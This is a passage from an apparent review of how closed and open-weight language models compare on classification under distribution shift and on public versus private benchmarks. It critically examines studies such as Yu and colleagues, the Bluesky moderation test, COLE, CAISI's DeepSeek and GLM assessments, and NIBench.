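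RoBERTa has the highest score in six of the eleven rows, once by only a tenth of a point. GPT-4 leads in three and GPT-3.5 in two. Yu and colleagues left GPT-4 out of four rows to save money, and RoBERTa won all four. For each prompted model, they reported the best score across zero-shot and few-shot prompts. This slightly overstates how well the prompted models would do in practice, since a real user has to choose a prompt before seeing the test results.

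Llama 2 never came first, but finding people and places in text was the only task for which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it, as they had RoBERTa. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data included the training sets of all three entity tests. The tuned model scored 88.1 on CoNLL, 60.9 on WNUT and 87.7 on WikiNER, ahead of GPT-3.5 on all three and behind RoBERTa on two. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned open models can rival closed ones, but their evidence comes from one task, tested in-distribution and mostly against the weaker of the two closed models.

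The tuned model was also sensitive to prompt format. Those scores came from prompts that used JSON, a structured data format. In a second format, the model scored between 58.7 and 80.5 without examples, but 0.0 on every dataset when the prompt included examples. The untuned 70B model had also done badly with examples in that format, scoring between 9 and 23, so fine-tuning appears to have worsened an existing weakness.

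### Where RoBERTa's lead came from

RoBERTa beat GPT-3.5 by 6.9 points at identifying which party Canadian users supported from their tweets around the 2021 election. To find out why, Yu and colleagues sampled 180 users whom exactly one of the two models had classified correctly. RoBERTa was right for 100 of them and GPT-3.5 for the other 80. A political scientist then tried to name each user's party from the tweets. The expert could not choose a party for 54 users, and matched the party given by the profile for only 76.

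GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert much more than RoBERTa did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.332 for GPT-3.5 and 0.068 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was still right more often than GPT-3.5 in this sample, even though its agreement with the expert was barely above chance. Yu and colleagues infer that RoBERTa had learned patterns with little political meaning. For example, one group of users might prefer the hashtag #ElectionCanada and another #Election2021.

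Such a pattern is a shortcut feature. It helps on other users from the same weeks but would probably be useless at the next election. RoBERTa had a further advantage because Yu and colleagues had continued its pretraining on all the tweets in the dataset before training it on any labels. They did not test it on a later election, so it is unclear how much of its lead would have remained.

### The claimed edge on the hardest tasks

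Yu and colleagues also conclude that the largest closed models keep an advantage on hard tasks that demand the most generalisation. They mean misinformation detection, because false claims are varied, change quickly and are hard to label. The closed models did lead on this task, with GPT-3.5 beating RoBERTa by 7 points on LIAR and 22 on CT-FAN-22, and Llama 2 70B by 19 and 18 points on the same datasets.

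The closed models led on misinformation, but GPT-4, the largest of them, did no better than GPT-3.5. It scored 2.2 points lower on LIAR and 1.7 lower on CT-FAN-22. Both differences are small compared with the spread that Yu and colleagues report for these scores, so the two models are best treated as equal.

WNUT 2017, a task that the paper's conclusion does not rest on, provides better evidence for GPT-4. It is a collection of new and unusual names, which a model cannot label just by remembering its training examples. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 10.5 points, RoBERTa by 5.5 and the fine-tuned Llama 2 by 4.2. This is the pattern the paper describes, but it comes from a single dataset, and the reported spreads are 3 points for GPT-4, about 3 for RoBERTa and 7 for the fine-tuned Llama 2.

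The gap between closed and open-weight models also wasn't consistently larger on tasks that required more generalisation. GPT-3.5 led Llama 2 70B by 19.7 points on the tweets from the 2021 Canadian election, slightly more than on either misinformation dataset. RoBERTa beat both models on the election tweets, apparently with the help of shortcuts.

The scoring method makes the misinformation results harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues asked each prompted model for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100, divided the range evenly among the labels, and substituted a random score when a model failed to give a valid one. LIAR's two labels are almost equally common, so guessing would score about 50%, as both versions of Llama 2 did. The models may have judged the claims badly, or they may often have failed to give a valid score. On CT-FAN-22, the researchers counted every article labelled "other"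 as an error for the prompted models, because a truthfulness score cannot express that label. This lowered the closed models' scores too, so their real lead over RoBERTa may be larger.

In the study's one cross-dataset test, RoBERTa scored 26.8 on CT-FAN-22 after training on LIAR, compared with 23.0 after training on CT-FAN-22 itself. CT-FAN-22 draws on 15 fact-checking websites and LIAR on only one, and Yu and colleagues argue that this variety stopped RoBERTa from learning anything useful. A simpler possible explanation is that CT-FAN-22 has 900 training examples, while LIAR has 10,269. GPT-3.5, without any training on the task, scored about 17 points higher than RoBERTa's better result.

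Some of that lead could come from memorisation. Fact-checkers publish their verdicts, and a model whose training data includes a verdict can label the claim without assessing it.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark that tests models on both familiar and shifted data. It covers five language tasks, each with one dataset for training and three others for testing under shift. With enough training data, small fine-tuned models clearly beat large language models on the original datasets, but large models prompted with examples did better on the shifted ones. This supports the idea that prompted large models cope better with shift, though it does not show whether closed models differ from open-weight ones.

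### How many labels a small model needs

Small models win when they have labelled data from the same source as the test. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures how much of this data they need, using Jev, a commercial service released in September 2026, as the comparison. Jev takes an input and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than text. It is closed and needs no training examples, but it is a specialised product, so the results may not apply to general models such as GPT-5.

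Iqbal and colleagues compared DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, with the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B, training both on increasing numbers of labelled examples. They fine-tuned Qwen with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. Three of the five datasets cover hate speech, financial sentiment and types of question. The other two, HWU64 and CLINC150, contain requests to a virtual assistant, sorted into 64 and 150 kinds respectively.

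DeBERTa overtook Jev after 100 to 250 labelled examples on hate speech and after 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64. Part of this difference comes from the number of classes. The hate speech task has three classes, so DeBERTa needed about 33 to 83 examples per class, close to the 39 to 78 it needed on HWU64. CLINC150 is an exception, since DeBERTa did not clearly overtake Jev there even with the full training set.

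The fine-tuned Qwen model needed fewer labels. It outperformed Jev with at most 100 labels on two datasets and at most 2,500 on all five. Its lead on CLINC150 was marginal and disappeared when the examples used to choose the best version of the model were counted in the label budget.

Two features of the design limit these results. Every system chose from 3 to 22 options that always included the right answer, which is easier than choosing from all 150 kinds of request. The trained models also learned from the same datasets the test items came from, so the label counts apply only to in-distribution inputs. A classifier that needs 250 labels to beat Jev on one collection of hate speech might need new labels for another.

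Iqbal and colleagues studied one kind of shift, a change in how common each label is. In their example, a bank sends a customer's message to a human whenever its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after a service outage, four in ten are. The bank needs to know whether answers given with 90% confidence are still correct as often as before. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

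The researchers resampled their test sets to simulate 50 moderate changes in label frequency. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, the difference was at most one point on every dataset, so neither the closed model nor the fine-tuned encoder had much of an advantage under this kind of shift. The simulation left the wording of messages within each class unchanged, though new wording would be most likely to make an encoder's shortcuts fail. Jev had a bigger problem before any shift, when its stated confidence on hate speech was off by about 28 percentage points on average, although its vendor describes it as calibrated.

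### New posts and a platform's own rules

Content moderation is a test closer to real use. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,000 posts from 2025 on the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled most of the disagreements. The team gave each model the platform's roughly 3,000-word policy and asked whether each post broke it. The general-purpose models had no special training for the task. The posts may have been in some models' pretraining data, but the researchers' labels were new.

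The closed models were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra (at its default "medium" reasoning level). The best open-weight models were Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (27 billion). The table gives F1 on three sets of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and unlabelled posts that resembled those. Its last row is calculated from the share of posts in each set that the researchers judged unsafe (2.7%, 83.7% and 34.6%).

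| System | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labelled | Similar posts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Flagging every post | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The tie in the middle column means very little, because a rule that flagged every post would score 0.91. Bluesky also scores 0.91 there, because it had flagged all of those posts. The zero in the last column is also a result of the selection, since the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had not flagged.

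On the random posts, which are the most realistic test, Gemini ranks first, followed by both open-weight models and then GPT-5.6, so the closed models do not all rank above the open-weight ones. Majumdar and colleagues report that many open-weight models beat GPT-5.6. Llama 4 Scout, for example, scored 0.44 on the random posts. But only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so a handful of different decisions could change the order. Gemini and Gemma each found about 18 of the unsafe posts, and Gemini ranked higher because it wrongly flagged roughly 15 harmless posts, compared with Gemma's 25.

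The open-weight models' results also depended on the kind of prompt. In a second experiment, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with ten typical posts for each label. Gemini scored 0.59 on the random posts, almost the same as before, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.42. Gemma, the only open-weight model that still used the examples effectively, dropped to 0.47. The comparison is slightly uneven because the open-weight models could not fit all the examples into memory at once and had to classify each post in three steps.

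Small specialised models did worst when the meaning of the labels changed. Fine-tuning two of them for one kind of safety judgment left them worse at a related one. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, from Llama 4 Scout to detect unsafe prompts and AI outputs under Meta's own list of harms. On the random posts, it scored 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44. Shieldstral, another safety model, is meant to accept any policy. It found 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged a third of all posts, so its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the Mistral model it was built from.

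### Essays marked under a new rubric

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of changed labels. It used 500 school essays that human markers had graded from 0 to 4 under six rubrics, each measuring a different aspect of critical thinking, such as how well the writer deals with counterarguments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, repeating this until every rubric had been held out once. The model was given the text of the new rubric but had not been trained on any essays graded under it. In the hardest version, the test essays were also new.

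| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 37.2% | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 39.9% | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict general traits as well | 43.6% | 40.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 49.2% | 41.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 53.2% | 45.0 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy and macro F1, without any training on graded essays. The best fine-tuned model nearly matched GPT-5-mini on macro F1 but was well behind it on accuracy. It was also trained to reproduce a closed model's ratings. GPT-4.1 had rated the essays on six "traits", which are general qualities of an argument, such as how clearly the essay states its claim. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

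Kumar and colleagues' abstract reports a comparison more favourable to the fine-tuned model, which has a macro F1 of 43.1, ahead of GPT-5-mini and 1.9 points behind GPT-5. The rubric in this comparison was new to the fine-tuned model, but it had trained on the test essays with human markers' grades under the other four rubrics. When the essays are also new, it trails GPT-5 by 4.7 points.

Fine-tuning on other rubrics still helped Llama under a rubric it had never seen, raising macro F1 by 13 points and accuracy by less than 3. Before training, the model gave most essays one of a few common grades. The larger gain in macro F1 suggests that training taught it to use the whole scale, which helps with rare grades under any rubric, but taught it less about how to apply a new criterion.

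### A French benchmark with mislabelled models

*COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim that closed models do better. It tested 95 models, without giving them examples, on 23 French tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase, inference, grammar and a few that require copying an answer out of a passage. It reports that closed models took the top 23 places by simple average across the tasks, led by GPT-5-mini with 70.1, and that the best open-weight model, "Qwen3-max", scored 49.1.

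The ranking does not support this description. It lists the model that scored 49.1 as Qwen-max, which the paper's list of models correctly classes as private. That list also classes DeepSeek's two models and GPT-oss-120B as private, because the researchers used them through online services. But DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of these models, so they are open-weight by the usual definition.

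| Model | Access | Place | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 1 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 4 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-chat | open-weight | 8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 13 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | open-weight | 18 | 62.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | open-weight | 20 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-max | closed | 25 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | open-weight | 26 | 45.2 |

Correcting the labels shrinks the closed models' lead from 21 points to 5 and puts DeepSeek-chat ahead of GPT-5. A wide gap remains between models the researchers accessed through a service and those they ran on their own machines. Their hardware limited the local models to about 32 billion parameters.

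Size may not explain all of that gap either. Twelve of the locally run models scored below 31.2, the score the researchers got by choosing answers at random. One of them, GPT-oss-20B, scored 29.7, while the larger GPT-oss model, run through a service, scored 62.0. A capable model should at least match random choice, so the program that extracted the answers may often have missed them in these models' output. Strict marking affected closed models too. Claude Opus 4 scored zero for exact matches on one copying test, and the researchers think models tend to rephrase the passage instead of quoting it.

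Some large differences between models look real. In two tests, models had to pick the meaning of a Quebec expression or regional term from ten candidates. Claude Opus 4 got 93% and 98% right, while most open-weight models were close to the random score of 9%. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute this gap to richer training data. They explain the whole ranking the same way, because "mini" models did as well as full-sized ones. That is weak evidence against size as the explanation, since developers have not disclosed the sizes of most of those mini models.

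COLE also has no defined shift. All of its test data was public before the models were tested, and Beauchemin and colleagues consider it highly probable that the models were trained on some of it.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What the test was, relative to training | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, names and parties | In-distribution for RoBERTa | RoBERTa in six of nine comparisons, GPT-4 in three |
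| Yu and colleagues, CT-FAN-22 | New dataset for a RoBERTa trained on LIAR | GPT-3.5, about level with GPT-4 |
| BOSS | Both kinds, tested separately | Small fine-tuned models in-distribution, prompted large models under shift |
| Iqbal and colleagues | In-distribution for the trained models | Jev with few labels, a fine-tuned 4B model with up to 2,500 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | New posts and a stated policy, with no task training for general models | Gemini 3.5 Flash, then two open-weight models, then GPT-5.6 |
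| Kumar and colleagues | New essays and new rubrics | GPT-5 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Public tests that may be in the training data | GPT-5-mini, with an open-weight model eighth |

Closed models score highest in every test where no competing model was trained on data from the same source as the test. Their lead is small when the open-weight models are recent and fairly large, as with Gemma 4 on Bluesky and DeepSeek on the French tests. The wider leads are mostly over much smaller or older models. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the 2023 study, the largest RoBERTa model had 354 million parameters, while Yu and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion and cite estimates of 220 billion to 1.76 trillion for GPT-4.

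The best closed model is often not its developer's largest. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on misinformation, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5 in French, and the Gemini model that led on Bluesky was from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line. A larger closed model clearly beat a smaller one from the same developer only on the essays and on the unusual names in WNUT.

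## How far open-weight models trail on public and on private tests

Each classification study compares a few models at one point in time. General benchmarks cover many more models over several years, so researchers can measure how many months open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. Most of these benchmarks test programming, mathematics or attacks on practice computer systems rather than classification. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes closest to classification because the model picks one of several given answers, though the options change with every question. The results therefore bear on classifiers only indirectly, as evidence of how well open-weight and closed models cope with unfamiliar material.

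### Why it matters whether a test is public

Developers can train on a public test, either deliberately or because text they collected from the web included its items. They can also train on tasks they built to closely resemble it. Both can raise the test score more than they improve the model's ability on new problems. Developers have less opportunity to do this with a private test because its items are not published, though they may still know what kind of task it contains and train on similar ones.

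Suppose two models both score 80% on a public coding test, but on a private one the first scores 70% and the second 55%. A drop means little by itself, since the private test may be harder. The second model's much larger drop suggests that familiarity with the public test contributed more to its score there, but only if both tests measure the same skill, which real pairs of tests rarely do.

Harder items can also widen a gap in percentage points without any difference in how models generalise, as the item response model showed. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem. If one skill determined performance on every test, an open-weight model would match the same older closed model on easy and hard tests, so its lag would be the same on both. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain a longer lag on private tests.

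### Timing the gap on 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and colleagues, May 2026) compares how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Håvard Tveit Ihle runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The paper divides each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that no open-weight model reached until DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

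The method assigns each gap to the date of the open-weight model's release. The result therefore measures the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models have matched, not how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones. It leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet, which keeps the latest figure comparable with earlier ones.

Ihle and colleagues estimate from about 110 crossings that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. They suspect that open-weight developers leave some test items in their training data, train towards the public tests, or both. They also speculate that the gap is larger still in real work, because developers train models on benchmark-like tasks even when they have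 not seen the test items.

The public and private tests also differ in the tasks they set and in who ran them. The three reasoning benchmarks had the longest lags and are all private, so the type of task could explain part of the result. Outside testers ran the private benchmarks, while many scores on the public ones came from developers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, every open-weight score that counted as a first crossing came from public or developer-reported figures. If developers chose favourable settings, the public lag would look shorter than it is.

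Some of the private tests may also have been less private for closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the organisers have to send their "semi-private" items to the developer's service. Any leak would help closed models reach a threshold early and so lengthen the measured lag. Ihle and colleagues acknowledge this and list only three of the eight private benchmarks as free of such doubts: WeirdML, SimpleBench, and the time-horizon tests by the evaluator METR, which measure how long a task a model can complete.

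Hosting is another possible source of error. To protect private items, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to keep data. If such a company sets a model up badly, the model can lose accuracy without anyone noticing. This lowers only the open-weight models' scores, mostly on private tests.

Benchmarks also cover models unevenly, and if one never tested an important model, the first crossing it records may be the wrong one. Ihle and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which crossings were plausible, then overruled it in several cases, always to include a crossing it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to have had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early.

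Nearly all of these errors would exaggerate the difference between private and public lags, so the true difference is probably smaller than four months. Results on WeirdML are some evidence that a difference exists. In this benchmark, each model writes code for 19 machine-learning problems, gets five attempts per run, and keeps its best result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that R1 had not caught up with o1-preview on these problems, and neither had any other open-weight model 11 months after o1-preview's release. On several other benchmarks, R1 had caught up in only the 4.3 months mentioned above.

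Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which it calls out-of-distribution benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check whether these benchmarks are out-of-distribution for closed models. The newsletter also warns against attributing the success of Chinese models to overfitting alone, and describes them as genuinely strong.

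### DeepSeek V4 Pro under one tester

A single tester can avoid several of these problems by running every model itself. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out two of the three mathematics tests, on which all four models scored between 92% and 99%.

| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
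|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience, science problems | public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, security challenges | public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
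| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first four tests and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. DeepSeek's own report, which used different benchmarks, had rated the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models then about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

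CAISI got that estimate by fitting an item response model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. An extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. CAISI weighted the five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The lag is the time between DeepSeek's release and that of the American model with about the same ability.

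CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran DeepSeek on its own machines, so cherry-picked benchmarks and poor third-party hosting don't explain the gap. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. That match is weaker evidence that the setup was right for PortBench, where a model has to work through a long programming job instead of answering a question.

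Interconnects objects that three benchmarks account for the large difference in ability scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The weighting by domain strengthens this objection. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only security test among the nine, ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, and PortBench is one of two software tests, so these three would carry half the total weight if only the nine tests counted.

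The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 scoring is weaker. A reader commenting on the analysis by Ihle and colleagues gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. By those figures, CAISI's method lowered both closed models' scores by about six points, so it is unlikely to have created the 33-point gap.

CAISI's table is mixed evidence that private tests expose weaknesses in open-weight models in particular. DeepSeek's public scores seem to overstate its ability relative to Opus 4.6. It matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test and FrontierScience and was within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. However, DeepSeek has nearly the same scores as GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model, on every software, security and science test, and does not trail it on PortBench, the private software test. DeepSeek's widest gap behind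 GPT-5.5 is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found another close match on public science questions and a wide gap on PortBench. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June, scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond and 42% on PortBench, compared with 96% and 78% for GPT-5.5. Closed models also rank differently on the two software tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. A model can therefore do unusually badly on PortBench for reasons unrelated to whether its weights are public.

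CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. That gap is shorter than DeepSeek's eight months, although GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek on PortBench. The July results do not include ARC-AGI-2, so some of the improvement may come from the change of tests. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

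### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and treated the open-weight model as level with a past leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

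This rule is generous to open-weight models. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). But Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so the rule may count it as level with models that have higher estimates. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

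Epoch also measured the gap in points on the index, where it averaged 8. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four are therefore closer than they seem. Epoch says its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

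Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a later and shorter estimate of the lag, based on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. An estimate made on release day will therefore be shorter than an average over the following months.

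| Estimate | Tests | When the open-weight model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ihle and colleagues, May 2026 | Eight private | It reaches the same score on the same test | 8–10 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, May 2026 | Nine public | It reaches the same score on the same test | 4–6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine, two of them held out | Its estimated ability is similar | About 8 months |
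| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Nine, one of them private | Its estimated ability is similar | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined index | The older model is not significantly better | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Combined index | It reaches the same score | 93 days |

The tests and rules differ from row to row, so the low figure for December does not prove that open-weight models have been catching up since May. Raschka's method gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, with no steady trend. A lag in days also depends on the pace of closed models, because the same difference in ability takes fewer days to cover when they improve quickly.

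Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new benchmarks for each. They find that in each new era, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the first leading closed model. For models that write out their reasoning, this took 8.5 months. For models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

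This is compatible with the growing gap that Ihle and colleagues found, because the lag in each era counts only the time until an open-weight model matches the closed model that began the era, however far the leading closed model has since advanced. Cloutier and colleagues also concede that developers can easily train towards public benchmarks. They say Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it. On GLM-5.2, at least, they agree with CAISI, whose tests include PortBench. Both put the model about level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

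The lag also varies with the subject and the length of the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated hacking operation that requires a model to chain many steps together. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. The institute found a larger gap on this simulation than on its narrow tests of single skills.

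Clark takes this as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones. Mistakes accumulate over a long task, but they do for older closed models too, so accumulation alone would not lengthen a lag measured in months. But closed developers may simply have trained their models more on long tasks, which would produce the same result without any general advantage on unfamiliar inputs.

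### When the instructions leave out the method

Another way to test generalisation is to keep the problem the same and remove some of the help. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) does this with 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. Each task gives the model a scientific goal and specifies the files it must produce. In one version, the model also receives a protocol listing the tools, steps and settings to use, while in the other it has to work out the method itself. A program then compares the model's files with reference results.

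All 11 closed models outscored all eight open-weight ones in both versions. Scores are averages over all tasks, with partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores with the protocol | 0.935–0.994 | 0.497–0.845 |
| Range of scores without it | 0.810–0.949 | 0.125–0.658 |
| Average loss | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The loss was greatest on tasks with many steps. The average score of the three best open-weight models fell by 0.61 on multistep analyses and by 0.14 on single operations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models they tested depend more on being told the procedure.

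The closed models started near the maximum score, which makes the difference in losses less informative. If removing the protocol made every task harder by the same 1.6 units on the item response scale, a model that scored 97% with the protocol would drop to 87%, and one that scored 70% would drop to 32%. These hypothetical losses of 10 and 38 points almost exactly match the averages in the study. NIBench scores include partial credit, so the formula fits them only roughly. Still, a difference in skill could produce most of the pattern without any special dependence on instructions.

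The choice of models also limits the comparison. Zhong and colleagues ran the open-weight models locally, and the largest size they list is 122 billion parameters. They did not test DeepSeek V4 Pro or any Kimi model. All the models worked inside a framework built on Anthropic's software for agents, which may have suited Claude models best. Tasks that ran out of time scored zero. Each model attempted each version of the tasks only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

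A further experiment in the study directly measured transfer to new tasks. Five models attempted 28 of the tasks without a protocol and wrote notes on what they had learned, with no change to their weights. They then used the notes on those tasks and on 28 others. All five improved on the practised tasks. On the new ones, the closed Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.131 and the open-weight gpt-oss gained 0.117, while two other open-weight models gained 0.03 or less. The closed GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on the practised tasks, by 0.250, but got slightly worse on the new ones.

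## What model size contributes

In several of the comparisons so far, the closed model was probably much larger than the open-weight or encoder model it was compared with. Size alone might therefore explain why closed models do better on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, researchers need models that differ in size and little else, and a way to distinguish a gain specific to shifted inputs from a general gain in accuracy.

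### Why more parameters might help

A model's parameters store what it has learned, so a larger model has room for rarer patterns. A small sentiment classifier may have learned that "terrible" and "waste of money" signal a negative review, but not a regional insult that appears a few times in a billion words. If reviews from that region turn up after deployment, only the larger model can use the insult as evidence.

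A larger network can also represent more features of an input. If it represents word order as well as shared words, it has an alternative to the overlap rule that HANS exposes. It may still rely on the overlap rule, because few training pairs in MNLI contradict it, and a network large enough to memorise those pairs can keep the rule and make no mistakes in training.

Larger models tend to be more accurate in-distribution, and accuracy on shifted data usually rises with in-distribution accuracy. A larger model can therefore do better on shifted data without any gain in effective robustness.

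### Parameters, active parameters and compute

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, which is a word or part of one. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for one token are its active parameters. A model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, needs as much memory as a dense model with 35 billion parameters, but only about as much computation per token as a dense model with 3 billion.

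Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as on size. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, training a dense 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Training a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 0.3 trillion tokens takes about a third as many, even though the model is larger.

Published comparisons usually change several of these things at once. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 language models from four families but based their main estimates of the effect of size on only two of those families. In the other two, the larger models were also newer and could read longer inputs. Even when all the models in a family are trained on the same text, the larger ones take more compute, so a measured effect of size normally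 includes the effect of that extra compute.

### A hundred pretrained image models

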